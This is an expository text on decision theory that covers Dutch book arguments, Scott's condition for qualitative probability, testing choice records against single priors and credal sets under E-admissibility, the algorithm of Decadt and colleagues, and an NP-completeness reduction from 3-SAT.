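De Finetti's Dutch book theorem is the case in which the agent's choices are purchases and sales at stated prices. An event is a set of states, and a ticket on event E pays 1 if E happens and nothing otherwise. Write 1_E for this list of payoffs. Suppose an agent names a price q(E) for each of several events and is willing both to buy and to sell tickets at that price. Buying a ticket on E changes the agent's payoffs by 1_E − q(E), and selling one changes them by q(E) − 1_E. The agent accepts both exchanges, so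 they must tie with doing nothing, and the prior must satisfy p(E) = q(E). The pooled theorem then becomes:

**Either the prices are the probabilities of the events under some prior, or some combination of purchases and sales makes the agent lose in every state.**

Such a combination is a Dutch book. Border (2020), in *The uses of alternatives in economic theory*, proves the theorem from the point of view of the person who takes the other side of the bets and wins whatever the agent loses. Border starts from odds instead of prices. Odds of λ to 1 against an event correspond to a ticket price of 1/(1 + λ), so odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a price of 0.25.

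In the tennis match with possible rain, suppose the agent's prices are 0.3 for a win by player 1, 0.3 for a win by player 2 and 0.7 for the match being finished. No price looks wrong by itself, but an opponent can sell the agent a ticket on the finish for 0.7 and buy the other two for a total of 0.6. If either player wins, the agent collects 1 and pays out 1. If it rains, no ticket pays. The agent loses 0.1 in every case. The certificate shows that the prices violate additivity, since the probability of a finish should be the sum of the probabilities of the two wins.

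Requiring people to buy and sell at the same price is a strong condition. Nakharutai and colleagues also consider people who state only the highest price they would pay. A bettor might buy a ticket on player 2 for at most 0.25 and sell one for at least 0.75. With no rain, the accepted exchanges are (−0.25, 0.75) and (0.75, −0.25), and every prior with p₂ between 0.25 and 0.75 gives neither a negative expected payoff. The bettor therefore avoids a sure loss without committing to an exact probability.

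Border applies the same argument to prices that depend on evidence. Suppose one urn is three quarters red and another is one quarter red, with the remaining balls white. Someone selects an urn and draws a ball, and a bookmaker who sees the ball sets a price for a ticket that pays if the mostly red urn was selected. Border proves that either the prices follow from one prior over the urns by Bayes' rule, or a bettor has a strategy with a positive expected gain whichever urn was selected.

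A bookmaker's price of 0.75 after a red ball fits a prior of 0.5 for the mostly red urn, but a price of 0.5 after a white ball fits a prior of 0.75. A bettor can gain on average with either urn by buying a ticket after red and selling one after white. The expected gain is 3/4 × 0.25 − 1/4 × 0.5 = 1/16 if the urn is the mostly red one, and −1/4 × 0.75 + 3/4 × 0.5 = 3/16 if it is the other. The bettor may still lose on a particular draw.

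Asset pricing has a version of this result. An arbitrage portfolio never requires a payment, today or in any state tomorrow, and pays something in at least one of these cases. Border shows that either an arbitrage portfolio exists or there are positive numbers π(s), one for each state, such that every asset's price is the sum of its payoffs weighted by these numbers. Suppose there are two states, a certain payment of 1 tomorrow costs 0.9 today, and a payment of 1 only in state 1 costs 0.3. Then π(1) is 0.3 and π(2) is 0.6, and dividing both by 0.9 gives the probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. These need not be anyone's beliefs, because people may pay more for money in a state where they expect to be poor. The test gives a prior only if the numbers in the options are utilities.

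### Why small checks fail

Choices between tickets show that we can't test for a prior with a few simple conditions on small groups of choices, even though most of the certificates so far involve two or three exchanges.

If an agent picks a ticket on E over a ticket on F, a prior that explains the pick must satisfy p(E) ≥ p(F). The agent's choices therefore rank events by probability, although nobody has mentioned a number. Any ranking that comes from a prior has the following properties:

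- Completeness: of any two events, at least one is at least as likely as the other.
- Transitivity: if E is at least as likely as F, and F as G, then E is at least as likely as G.
- Additivity: if G overlaps with neither E nor F, then adding G to both leaves their ranking unchanged.
- Nontriviality: no event is less likely than the impossible event, and the certain event is more likely than it.

De Finetti conjectured that every ranking with these properties comes from a prior, according to *Belief as Willingness to Bet* (2014). When there are fewer than five states he was right, as *Simplicial Complexes Obtained from Qualitative Probability Orders* (2011) notes. In 1959 Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg published a counterexample with five states, a, b, c, d and e. Write abd for the event that a, b or d obtains, ∅ for the impossible event, and > for "is more likely than". Their ranking, in Border's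 presentation, includes

abd > ce > abc > be > ad > ac > bcd > e > cd > ab > a > bd > bc > d > c > b > ∅.

These are 17 of the 32 events. The other 15 are complements of events in this chain, and they rank in the reverse order. For example, a > bd, so ace (the complement of bd) ranks above bcde (the complement of a). The ranking is complete, transitive and additive, but four of its comparisons together exclude every prior.

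| Ticket chosen over ticket rejected | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a over bd | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| cd over ab | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| be over ad | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| abd over ce | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four comparisons are strict and their sum is zero, so this is a certificate of Motzkin's kind. Suppose the agent holds tickets on bd, ab, ad and ce and would pay 0.01 for each of the four exchanges. After all four, the agent's tickets pay the same total in every state as before, but the agent is 0.04 poorer.

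The inconsistency is easy to miss. Dividing the weights 71, 20, 42, 50 and 102 for a, b, c, d and e by their total, 285, gives a prior that agrees with the ranking on every pair of events except ce and abd, where it makes ce slightly more likely. There are 496 pairs, so an observer who saw every choice but this one could explain all 495 with that prior.

It also matters that the comparisons are strict. The weights 7, 2, 4, 5 and 10, divided by 28, never put two events in the wrong order, but they make the two events in each row of the table equally likely. An observer who knew only the agent's picks could therefore explain them all by this prior, and would need to know about the rejections to see that no prior explains all the choices. *Simplicial Complexes Obtained from Qualitative Probability Orders* reports that if we treat each comparison as weak, some prior fits every ranking of events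 over five states that has de Finetti's properties, but some rankings over six states have those properties and conflict with every prior.

### Scott's condition

Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg also found a condition that guarantees a prior, and Dana Scott simplified it in *Measurement structures and linear inequalities* (1964). Border's version of Scott's condition applies to any finite list of pairs of events (E₁, F₁), …, (E_m, F_m), possibly with repeated pairs, in which the agent considers each Eᵢ at least as likely as Fᵢ. If every state belongs to as many of the E's as of the F's, then the agent must consider the two events in each pair equally likely.

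Chevyrev, Searles and Slinko (2011), in *On the Number of Facets of Polytopes Representing Comparative Probability Orders*, describe such a list as a trade, because rearranging the elements of the E's turns them into the F's. The condition forbids a trade in which every exchange is a strict improvement, and the four comparisons of Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg form such a trade.

Transitivity and additivity are special cases of the condition. If an agent ranks A at least as high as B, B at least as high as C, and C strictly above A, then the pairs (A, B), (B, C) and (C, A) violate the condition, since each event appears once on each side. If the agent ranks A at least as high as B, but ranks B ∪ G strictly above A ∪ G for some G that overlaps with neither A nor B, then the pairs (A, B) and (B ∪ G, A ∪ G) violate it.

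A complete and nontrivial ranking comes from a prior exactly when it satisfies Scott's condition. To see that the condition is necessary, suppose a prior p gives the ranking. The sum p(E₁) + … + p(E_m) includes the probability of each state once for every E that contains it. Each state is in as many F's as E's, so p(F₁) + … + p(F_m) is the same. Since p(Eᵢ) ≥ p(Fᵢ) for every i, the two sums can be equal only if p(Eᵢ) = p(Fᵢ) for every i.

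For the other direction, suppose no prior gives the ranking. Motzkin's theorem then supplies a certificate, with a positive weight on at least one strict comparison. Every entry in the difference vectors is −1, 0 or 1, so we can choose rational weights and multiply them by a common denominator to get whole numbers. We then list each comparison as many times as its weight. The difference vectors in this list add up to zero or less in every state. Wherever the sum is negative, we add copies of the comparison of that single state with the impossible event until the sum is zero. Every state now belongs to as many of the E's as of the F's, and at least one comparison in the list is strict, so the ranking violates Scott's condition.

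The argument also works for ordinary options if their utilities are rational numbers. When no prior fits a record of picks and rejections, we can prove this with a finite list of accepted exchanges, each used a whole number of times.

Scott's condition is an infinite family of conditions, one for each length of list. If the ranking has no ties and de Finetti's properties hold, lists of two or three pairs can't violate it, so four is the shortest length that adds a constraint. No fixed length is enough for every number of states. *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) cites Peter Fishburn's result that for every n from 6 upwards, there is a ranking over n states that passes every check involving at most n − 2 different comparisons and fails one involving n − 1. The paper uses this to prove that, with the ordinary rules of inference, no finite set of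 axiom schemes captures all the valid reasoning about which events are more likely.

### At most n inequalities are needed

For a given number of states, however, Helly's theorem implies a limit. In a space of d dimensions, if every d + 1 sets in a finite collection of at least d + 1 convex sets have a point in common, then all the sets in the collection do.

With n states, the priors form a region of n − 1 dimensions, because the last probability follows from the others. For two states the region is a line segment, and for three it is a triangle. Each comparison, weak or strict, is a linear inequality in the prior. Any average of two priors that satisfy the inequality also satisfies it, so the comparison is true in a convex part of the region. Therefore, if a record of choices fits no prior, some set of at most n inequalities from the record also fits no prior.

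With two states, two exchanges are always enough to expose an inconsistency. The example of Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg has five states and needs four comparisons. *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* gives an upper limit of n + 1 different comparisons for Scott's condition. This limit is higher than the one from Helly's theorem because it includes comparisons of single states with the impossible event, which express the requirement that probabilities can't be negative. When we apply Helly's theorem to a region of priors, we already assume this requirement.

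Checking fewer than n inequalities at a time may not be enough. Suppose exactly one of ten horses wins a race, and an agent sells a ticket on each horse for 0.09 that pays 1 if that horse wins. The agent receives 0.90 and pays out 1, losing 0.10 whichever horse wins. Each sale requires the prior to give that horse a probability of at most 0.09, so no prior fits all ten sales. But any nine of the sales fit a prior that gives those nine horses 0.09 each and the remaining horse 0.19.

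The limit bounds the length of the shortest proof of inconsistency, but it doesn't provide a good way to find one. With 20 states and 100 inequalities, there are more than 10²⁰ sets of 20 to try. A linear program checks all 100 inequalities at once, and if they have no solution, the weights it returns identify a small inconsistent set.

### Selection functions

Mierzewski applies the same method to selection functions, a different kind of choice function. A selection function returns a subset of each event, which here represents the strongest conclusion a person would draw after learning that the event happened. The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb proposed that people should believe the strongest proposition whose probability would stay high after any new evidence compatible with it. Mierzewski asks which selection functions a single prior could produce in this way, starting with the case where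 "high" means above one half.

For example, suppose three states have probabilities 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. Someone who follows Leitgeb's rule believes that state 1 or state 2 obtains, because each is more probable than state 3. If they then learn that state 3 does not obtain, they conclude that state 1 obtains, even though they already believed this about state 3. A plausibility ranking can't reproduce this pattern, because states 1 and 2 would have to be tied at the top, and they would still be tied after state 3 was ruled out.

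An observer who knows the selections but not the probabilities can translate the selections into inequalities. Take a state x and an event X that doesn't contain it. If the person would select x alone after learning that x or X has happened, p(x) > p(X). If not, p(x) ≤ p(X). In the example, the person selects state 1 from states 1 and 2, so p₁ > p₂. The person does not select state 1 alone from all three states, so p₁ ≤ p₂ + p₃. Mierzewski gives simpler conditions under which these comparisons determine all other selections, then uses Motzkin's theorem to find a condition like Scott's that guarantees a prior.

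This required a more general result than Scott's. Scott assumed that the agent ranks every pair of events, so a strict comparison is just the absence of the opposite weak one. Mierzewski proves a version for any lists of strict and weak comparisons, even if they leave many pairs of events uncompared. Records of choices are usually incomplete too, because an observer may know some of an agent's picks and rejections but nothing about most pairs of options.

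## What changes when different choices may rest on different priors?

An agent with a credal set can accept different options because of different priors, but it rejects an option only if no prior in the set makes it best. How much an observer can test therefore depends on whether the data consist of acceptances, rejections or both.

### Picks alone

Suppose the observer knows only what the agent picked and allows any credal set. The set of all priors explains every pick that any other credal set explains, so picks from different menus can't conflict. By Pearce's lemma, a pick can be explained unless some mixture of the other options on its menu is better in every state.

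No single prior explains why someone takes (1, −2) over nothing on one occasion and (−2, 1) over nothing on another, but a credal set permits both choices if it contains one prior with p₁ ≥ 2/3 and another with p₂ ≥ 2/3. An observer who knows something about the credal set can rule out more choices. For instance, if every prior in it gives each state a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, it permits neither gamble.

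Picks also become easier to test if the agent has a fixed way of choosing among acceptable options. In *Justifiable choice*, Heller (2012) studies agents who have several preference relations, called justifications, and may use any of them in any decision. *Choosing for the Right Reasons* (2023) adds a fixed preference. The agent finds the options that are best under at least one justification, then takes the one that the fixed preference ranks highest.

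Suppose the justifications are expected utilities under various priors and the fixed preference has no ties. Then a bettor can't pick g = (1, 0) from {f, g} and f = (0, 1) from {f, g, h}, where h = (0.4, 0.4). Since f is acceptable in the larger menu, it is also acceptable in the smaller one, so the fixed preference must rank g above f. But any prior that makes g at least as good as f gives g an expected utility of at least 0.5, which is more than h offers. So g is acceptable in the larger menu too, and the bettor would have to pick it there as well. If the bettor may instead choose freely among acceptable options, both picks are allowed.

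### One acceptable option in each menu

Now suppose the observer knows that the agent accepts exactly one option from each menu and rejects the others. Then a single prior can explain any choices that a set of priors can. Take any prior p from a credal set that reproduces the choices. In each menu, some option is best under p and therefore E-admissible. The agent accepts only one option, so it must be this one, and it is strictly better than the rest under p. So p reproduces all the choices by itself.

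Rejections alone don't require a set of priors either. If a credal set explains some rejections, no rejected option is best under any prior in the set, so an agent with only one of these priors would reject the same options.

A set of priors can explain the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn problem only if we treat those choices as picks. If the person rejects urn B both times, every prior in the set must explain both rejections, and no prior does.

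If the person merely picks urn A both times, some priors in the set can favour yellow and others black. These picks even follow from Levi's secondary criterion if the set contains every prior that gives red probability 1/3, because the chance of winning either bet is 2/3 with urn A but only 1/3 with urn B under the least favourable prior.

So when we know the status of every option, sets of priors add explanatory power only if the agent accepts several options from the same menu. According to *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), economists typically interpret such options as the ones the agent might choose. To collect such data, an observer has to learn which options the agent would have been willing to take but did not.

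### A criterion for choice sets

Suppose a record covers finitely many menus and lists some options that the agent accepts and some that the agent rejects. It may say nothing about other options. Let P* be the set of priors under which no rejected option is best in its menu. Then:

**Some credal set agrees with the record exactly when P* is non-empty and every accepted option is best in its menu under some prior in P\*.**

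For the first direction, suppose a credal set P agrees with the record. No rejected option is best under any prior in P, because it would then be E-admissible, so every prior in P belongs to P*. Every accepted option is best under some prior in P, and therefore under some prior in P*.

Conversely, suppose P* is non-empty and every accepted option is best in its menu under some prior in P*. Then P* itself can serve as the credal set, because it makes every accepted option E-admissible and no rejected option E-admissible, and so agrees with the record. If the record covers every option on its menus, P* reproduces the choice function on those menus.

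P* is the largest credal set that agrees with the record, but a much smaller one is enough. We can keep one prior from P* for each accepted option, chosen so that the option is best under it, and discard the rest. A record with ten acceptances therefore needs at most ten priors.

Seidenfeld and colleagues use similar ideas in their work on complete choice functions. They call a prior a local Bayes model for an option if it makes that option best in its menu. They call a prior a global Bayes model for the choice function if, in every menu, the agent accepts all the options that are best under that prior. In these terms, each accepted option needs a local model that is also global across the recorded menus.

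To see what a set of priors can explain, suppose a bettor chooses between g and bets of the form f + s, which add a bonus of s to f in each state. The expected utility of f + s is p₂ + s, and that of g is 1 − p₂.

| Menu | Bettor accepts | Priors that make f + s best | Priors that make g best |
|---|---|---|---|
| {f, g} | both | p₂ ≥ 0.5 | p₂ ≤ 0.5 |
| {f + 0.05, g} | both | p₂ ≥ 0.475 | p₂ ≤ 0.475 |
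| {f + 0.3, g} | only f + 0.3 | p₂ ≥ 0.35 | p₂ ≤ 0.35 |

No single prior reproduces these choices, because the first menu requires p₂ = 0.5 and the second requires p₂ = 0.475. Only g is rejected, and only from the third menu, so P* contains the priors with p₂ above 0.35. These include the prior with p₂ = 0.4, which makes g best in the first two menus, and the prior with p₂ = 0.6, which makes each version of f best. Together, these two priors form a credal set that reproduces all three choices.

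Now suppose the bettor rejects g when f has a bonus of 0.05 but accepts both bets when the bonus is 0.3. Rejecting g in the first case requires p₂ to be above 0.475 for every prior in the set, while accepting it in the second requires p₂ to be at most 0.35 for at least one, so no credal set can explain both choices. Adding the strict comparison (f + 0.05) − g to the weak comparison g − (f + 0.3) gives the certificate (−0.25, −0.25). A set of priors can therefore explain why a small bonus fails to settle a choice, but not why a small bonus settles it and a larger one doesn't.

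The criterion also covers data that contain only picks or only rejections. With only picks, P* contains every prior, because no rejection rules any out. If the data contain only rejections, there are no acceptances to check, so P* just has to be non-empty.

| What the observer knows | When a credal set explains it | When a single prior explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Picks | No mixture of rivals beats a pick in every state of its own menu | One prior makes every pick best |
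| Rejections | P* is non-empty | The same |
| Full choice sets with one member each | P* is non-empty | The same |
| Full choice sets of any size | Each accepted option is best under some prior in P* | One prior in P* makes all the accepted options best |

*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) describes a parallel for choices without probabilities. A choice function is pseudo-rational if it accepts the options that come first in at least one of several orderings, which corresponds to E-admissibility. The Pareto version accepts every option that no single rival beats in all the orderings, which corresponds to maximality. Pseudo-rationality requires less consistency between choice sets than the Pareto version does. With priors, fewer orderings are available because each must come from expected utilities.

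### Why P* can have gaps

If several priors each satisfy a list of linear inequalities, so does any average of them, but P* doesn't always contain the averages of its members. Suppose the sure payment is h = (0.6, 0.6), and a bettor accepts f and g from {f, g, h} but rejects h. Since h is best when p₂ is between 0.4 and 0.6, P* consists of the priors with p₂ below 0.4 and those with p₂ above 0.6. The bettor needs a prior with p₂ below 0.4 to accept g and one with p₂ above 0.6 to accept f. A credal set containing only p₂ = 0.3 and p₂ = 0.7 reproduces the choice, but no convex set does, because it would also have to contain priors with p₂ between 0.4 and 0.6, where h is best.

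In general, the priors that make a given option best form a convex region. Each rejection removes one such region from the set of all priors, and what remains may not be convex or may fall into separate parts.

We can also describe P* by what it contains. Under any prior in P*, some option in each menu is best, and it isn't one of the rejected options. So it is one of the remaining options, and it is strictly better than all the rejected ones. Conversely, if every rejected option is worse than some remaining option, then no rejected option is best. P* therefore consists of the priors p that satisfy this condition:

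For every rejected option w, there is a remaining option v in the same menu with p·v > p·w.

Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues (2022) prove this as their first proposition in *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices*, so we never have to compare rejected options with one another. But the option v that beats w can change from one prior to the next. In the example, f beats h when p₂ is above 0.6, and g beats it when p₂ is below 0.4. If we fix which v should beat each w, the priors that satisfy the resulting linear inequalities form a convex set. P* is the union of these sets over all possible assignments of a v to each w. If only one option remains in each menu, there is only one assignment, and P* is convex.

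Seidenfeld and colleagues give a medical example in which averaging two priors changes the choice. A doctor can use treatment T₁, which works only if the patient has no allergy, or T₂, which works only if the patient has one. Under a third plan, T₃, the doctor pays a fee of 0.01 for a weather report, then uses T₂ if it is sunny and T₁ if it is cloudy. One expert assigns a probability of 0.4 to an allergy and 0.2 to sunshine, and another assigns 0.6 and 0.8. Both consider the weather irrelevant to the allergy.

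| | T₁ | T₂ | T₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Expert 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Average of the two priors | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Each expert would reject T₃, but T₃ is best under the average of their priors. Under the averaged prior, sunshine is evidence of an allergy, because the expert who expects one also expects the other. A credal set that contains only the two experts' priors rejects T₃, while its convex version accepts it. But a single prior could also produce this choice, so the choice alone doesn't prove that the doctor's credal set is non-convex. If each of the four combinations of allergy and weather has probability 1/4, T₁ and T₂ tie at 0.5 and T₃ is worth 0.49.

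### From old rejections to new choices

Decadt and colleagues want to use an agent's known rejections to make new decisions. They start from a rejection assessment, a finite list of menus with the options the agent definitely rejects from each. They don't assume the agent accepts all the remaining options.

The assessment is consistent with E-admissibility if P* is non-empty. In that case, many credal sets usually agree with the assessment, and they may lead to different decisions on a new menu. A larger credal set never rejects more options, so the most cautious of these sets is the largest, P*. Decadt and colleagues call the resulting choice function the E-admissible extension of the assessment. It rejects an option only if every credal set that agrees with the assessment rejects it.

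The same computation tests a record that includes acceptances. We find the E-admissible extension of the rejections alone and check whether it accepts everything the agent accepted.

*Inference with Choice Functions Made Practical* (Decadt, De Bock and de Cooman, 2020) has an example that illustrates both uses. A farming company has a large order from abroad, but government regulations may prevent the delivery. The company can deliver in state 1 but not in state 2. Preparing the whole order gives (5, −3). The company's adviser considers the menu {(5, −3), (3, −2), (1, −1), (−2, 1)}, rejects the last two options and remains undecided between the first two. The adviser also chooses (−4, 8) from {(3, 1), (−4, 8)}. Then the adviser falls ill, and the company has to choose from {(−3, 4), (0, 1), (4, −3)}.

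The 2020 paper answers such questions with general axioms for choice functions. Under E-admissibility, each rejection limits p₁, the probability that the company can deliver:

- The rejection of (1, −1) requires p₁ > 1/3, whichever of the two remaining options beats it.
- The rejection of (−2, 1) requires p₁ > 4/11 if (5, −3) beats it and p₁ > 3/8 if (3, −2) does. One of them is enough, so the requirement is p₁ > 4/11.
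- The rejection of (3, 1) requires p₁ < 1/2.

P* therefore contains the priors with p₁ strictly between 4/11 and 1/2. Under all of them, (−3, 4) is the best option on the new menu, so the company should take it.

The extension also rejects (3, −2) from the first menu, although the adviser was undecided about it. No prior makes (3, −2) best, because a lottery that selects (5, −3) with probability 0.73 and (−2, 1) otherwise is worth (3.11, −1.92), which is better in both states. If the adviser was undecided only in the sense of not yet having ruled out (3, −2), the record is consistent and the rejection follows from the theory. If the adviser considers (3, −2) acceptable, no credal set can reproduce the record.

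### The algorithm

To find out whether the extension accepts an option u from a new menu, we need a prior that is in P* and makes u best. Decadt and colleagues' first theorem divides this problem into linear ones. For each rejected option w in the assessment, list the difference vectors v − w for all the options v that remain in its menu. Then select one vector from each list, and call the selected vectors d₁, …, d_m. The extension accepts u exactly when, for at least one selection, some prior p satisfies

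- p·dⱼ > 0 for every j, so that each rejected option is worse than the option we selected to beat it
- p·(u − a) ≥ 0 for every rival a of u on the new menu.

In the farm example, two of the three rejected options have two difference vectors each and the third has one, so there are 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 selections.

Linear programs don't allow strict inequalities. Decadt and colleagues therefore drop the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1 and rescale, as in the proof of Motzkin's theorem. Their primal program looks for numbers x₁, …, xₙ that satisfy

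- xₖ ≥ 0 for every state k
- x·dⱼ ≥ 1 for every j
- x·(u − a) ≥ 0 for every rival a.

Dividing a solution x by the sum of its entries gives a prior p of the required kind, and dividing such a prior by the smallest p·dⱼ gives a solution.

The dual program looks for a certificate that there is no such prior. It assigns a non-negative weight to every vector dⱼ and every vector u − a, and requires that

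- the weighted sum of all these vectors is at most 0 in every state
- the weights on the vectors dⱼ add up to at least 1.

The second theorem says that exactly one of the two programs has a solution. Decadt and colleagues prove it by applying Farkas' lemma to the primal program. As in Motzkin's theorem, at least one strict comparison must have a positive weight. Requiring the weights on the strict comparisons to sum to at least 1 is equivalent, because we can multiply all the weights by the same positive number.

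The algorithm goes through the selections one at a time and solves either program for each. It accepts u and stops as soon as it finds a suitable prior, and rejects u if it finds none. One prior is therefore enough to prove that u is acceptable, but proving that it isn't requires a certificate for every selection. If each menu in the assessment has only one remaining option, there is one selection and one program to solve. Otherwise, there can be many selections, which can increase the running time.

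We can check whether the assessment is consistent by running the algorithm on a menu whose only option is (0, …, 0). Because there are no other options to compare it with, the algorithm accepts it exactly when P* is non-empty.

Decadt and colleagues compare their method with 2005 algorithms by Utkin and Augustin and by Kikuti and colleagues, which essentially handled comparisons between pairs of options, in the form of weak inequalities. Comparisons between sets of options lead to strict inequalities and allow P* to be non-convex. Decadt and colleagues leave assessments with weak inequalities to future work. But if we already know that every prior in the credal set satisfies a weak linear inequality, such as a limit on the probability of rain, we can add it to the inequalities for u, and the proof of the second theorem still works.

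### An example with three states

Decadt and colleagues illustrate their method with these six options:

- v₁ = (−1, 2, −2)
- v₂ = (−2, 2, −1)
- v₃ = (0, 3, −11)
- v₄ = (0, −7, −1)
- v₅ = (2, 5, −9)
- v₆ = (0, −2, −1)

The agent rejects v₂, v₃ and v₄ from {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄}, and rejects v₁ from {v₁, v₅, v₆}. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the requirements on the prior are simple.

| Rejected option | Difference vectors | Requirement |
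|---|---|---|
| v₂ | v₁ − v₂ = (1, 0, −1) | p₁ > p₃ |
| v₃ | v₁ − v₃ = (−1, −1, 9) | p₃ > 0.1 |
| v₄ | v₁ − v₄ = (−1, 9, −1) | p₂ > 0.1 |
| v₁ | v₅ − v₁ = (3, 3, −7) or v₆ − v₁ = (1, −4, 1) | p₃ < 0.3 or p₂ < 0.2 |

The word "or" in the last row makes P* non-convex. P* is the union of two overlapping convex pieces, one with p₃ < 0.3 and the other with p₂ < 0.2. It excludes the priors with p₃ ≥ 0.3 and p₂ ≥ 0.2, because under them v₁ is at least as good as both v₅ and v₆.

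The new menu is {w₁, w₂, w₃}, with w₁ = (1, −3, 1), w₂ = (1, 1, −2) and w₃ = (0, 0, 0). There are two selections, one for each piece of P*, so the algorithm solves at most two programs for each option.

The prior (0.6, 0.15, 0.25) is in P*. Under it, w₁ is worth 0.4, w₂ is worth 0.25 and w₃ is worth 0, so the algorithm accepts w₁. If we select v₅ − v₁, the smallest of the four strict margins is p₁ − p₃ = 0.35. Dividing the prior by 0.35 gives (12/7, 3/7, 5/7), a solution to the primal program. The prior (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) is also in P*. Under it, w₂ is worth 0.4 and w₁ is worth 0.2, so the algorithm also accepts w₂.

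For w₃, the algorithm finds no suitable prior in either piece. There is a certificate for each:

- 3(w₃ − w₂) + (v₅ − v₁) = 3(−1, −1, 2) + (3, 3, −7) = (0, 0, −1)
- (w₃ − w₁) + (v₆ − v₁) = (−1, 3, −1) + (1, −4, 1) = (0, −1, 0)

If a prior made v₅ better than v₁ and w₃ at least as good as w₂, the first sum would have a positive expected value under that prior. This is impossible because the sum is not positive in any state. So w₂ is better than w₃ under every prior that makes v₅ better than v₁. By the second certificate, w₁ is better than w₃ under every prior that makes v₆ better than v₁. Every prior in P* makes v₅ or v₆ better than v₁, so w₃ is not best under any of them.

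The E-admissible extension therefore accepts {w₁, w₂}. The preprint gives {w₁, w₃}, but this is a slip, since its own argument shows that the extension rejects w₃ and accepts w₂.

The certificates for w₃ involve only the rejection of v₁. The other three rejections make P* smaller, but they aren't needed to rule out w₃.

Averaging one prior from each piece of P* shows why one certificate isn't enough. The table gives the expected utilities.

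| Prior | v₁ | v₅ | v₆ | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.43, 0.15, 0.42), in P* | −0.97 | −2.17 | −0.72 | 0.40 | −0.26 | 0 |
| (0.35, 0.37, 0.28), in P* | −0.17 | 0.03 | −1.02 | −0.48 | 0.16 | 0 |
| (0.39, 0.26, 0.35), their average | −0.57 | −1.07 | −0.87 | −0.04 | −0.05 | 0 |

Under the first prior, v₆ beats v₁, and under the second, v₅ beats v₁, but under their average v₁ is the best of the three. The average also makes w₃ best on the new menu. If we replaced P* with its convex version, we would therefore accept both w₃ and v₁, although the agent rejected v₁.

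No mixture of w₁ and w₂ beats w₃ under both of the first two priors, because the first requires a weight of more than 0.39 on w₁ and the second requires less than 0.25. Schervish and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the credal set is closed and convex. For each inadmissible option, some mixture of the E-admissible options then has a higher expected utility under every prior in the set. With P*, we need a separate argument for each piece. Under maximality, w₃ would be acceptable here, since w₂ is worse than w₃ under the first prior and w₁ is worse under the second.

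If we follow Levi and require credal sets to be convex, there is no largest set that agrees with the agent's rejections. Each of the two pieces of P* is convex and agrees with those rejections. But a convex set containing both would also contain the average prior in the table, so it would make v₁ acceptable.

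## How is the test run on large or noisy data?

The one-prior test stays practical for long records. Suppose an agent picks from 1,000 menus of 11 options each, and there are 20 states. The picks give 10,000 inequalities in 20 unknown probabilities. Interior-point and ellipsoid methods solve any linear program in polynomial time, so the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input. We also don't have to give the solver all the inequalities at once. We can start with a few, find a prior that satisfies them, add the inequalities from the record that this prior violates most, and solve again. If the inequalities collected so far have no solution, the whole record has none either.

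If different picks may rest on different priors, each menu needs only its own small linear program. Rejections are harder because each rejected option may have several candidates for the option that beats it, and the 2022 algorithm may have to solve one program for every combination of candidates. With 20 rejected options and 3 candidates for each, there are 3²⁰ = 3,486,784,401 combinations. If the record is inconsistent, the algorithm has to check them all, which takes about 40 days at 1,000 programs a second. With 40 rejected options, it takes about 385 million years.

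Certificates can shorten the search. If a selection fails because two of its difference vectors conflict, every selection containing those two vectors also fails. With 20 rejected options and 3 candidates for each, one such certificate rules out a ninth of all selections. A search that adds one vector at a time and backtracks as soon as the vectors conflict can therefore skip most of the selections on many records, but probably not on all.

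### A reduction from 3-SAT

A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that we can check in polynomial time. It is NP-complete if we can also translate every problem in NP into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time method for one NP-complete problem would give one for all of them, but nobody has found such a method.

Deciding whether a rejection assessment is consistent is in NP, because we can prove a "yes" by naming the option that beats each rejected one and solving a single linear program. To show that this problem is NP-complete, we can translate 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into it. An instance of 3-SAT has k variables and a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". The question is whether some assignment of true or false to the variables makes every clause true.

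For each variable xᵢ, create two states, Tᵢ and Fᵢ. The option for xᵢ pays 1 in Tᵢ and −1 in Fᵢ, the option for "not xᵢ" pays the reverse, and both pay 0 in all other states. Each clause becomes a menu with its three options and the zero option, from which the agent rejects zero. For "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", the menu is:

| Option | T₁ | F₁ | T₂ | F₂ | T₃ | F₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
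| not x₂ | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| zero (rejected) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an assignment makes every clause true, and let a prior give probability 1/k to Tᵢ if xᵢ is true and to Fᵢ if xᵢ is false. Each clause contains a true literal, and the option for that literal has expected utility 1/k, so it beats zero. This prior therefore explains all the rejections.

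Conversely, suppose a prior explains all the rejections. Call xᵢ true if Tᵢ is more probable than Fᵢ, and false otherwise. In each menu, some option has positive expected utility. If it is the option for xᵢ, then Tᵢ is more probable than Fᵢ and xᵢ is true, and if it is the option for "not xᵢ", then Fᵢ is more probable and xᵢ is false, so the clause is true in both cases. The assessment is therefore consistent exactly when the clauses have a solution.

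The result also implies that if every inconsistent rejection assessment had a short proof of inconsistency, every unsolvable instance of 3-SAT would have a short proof that it has no solution. Most complexity theorists doubt that such proofs always exist. By contrast, when no single prior fits a set of picks, Farkas' lemma provides a short proof of this.

### When there are few states

The reduction needs two new states for every variable. If the number of states is fixed, consistency takes only polynomial time.

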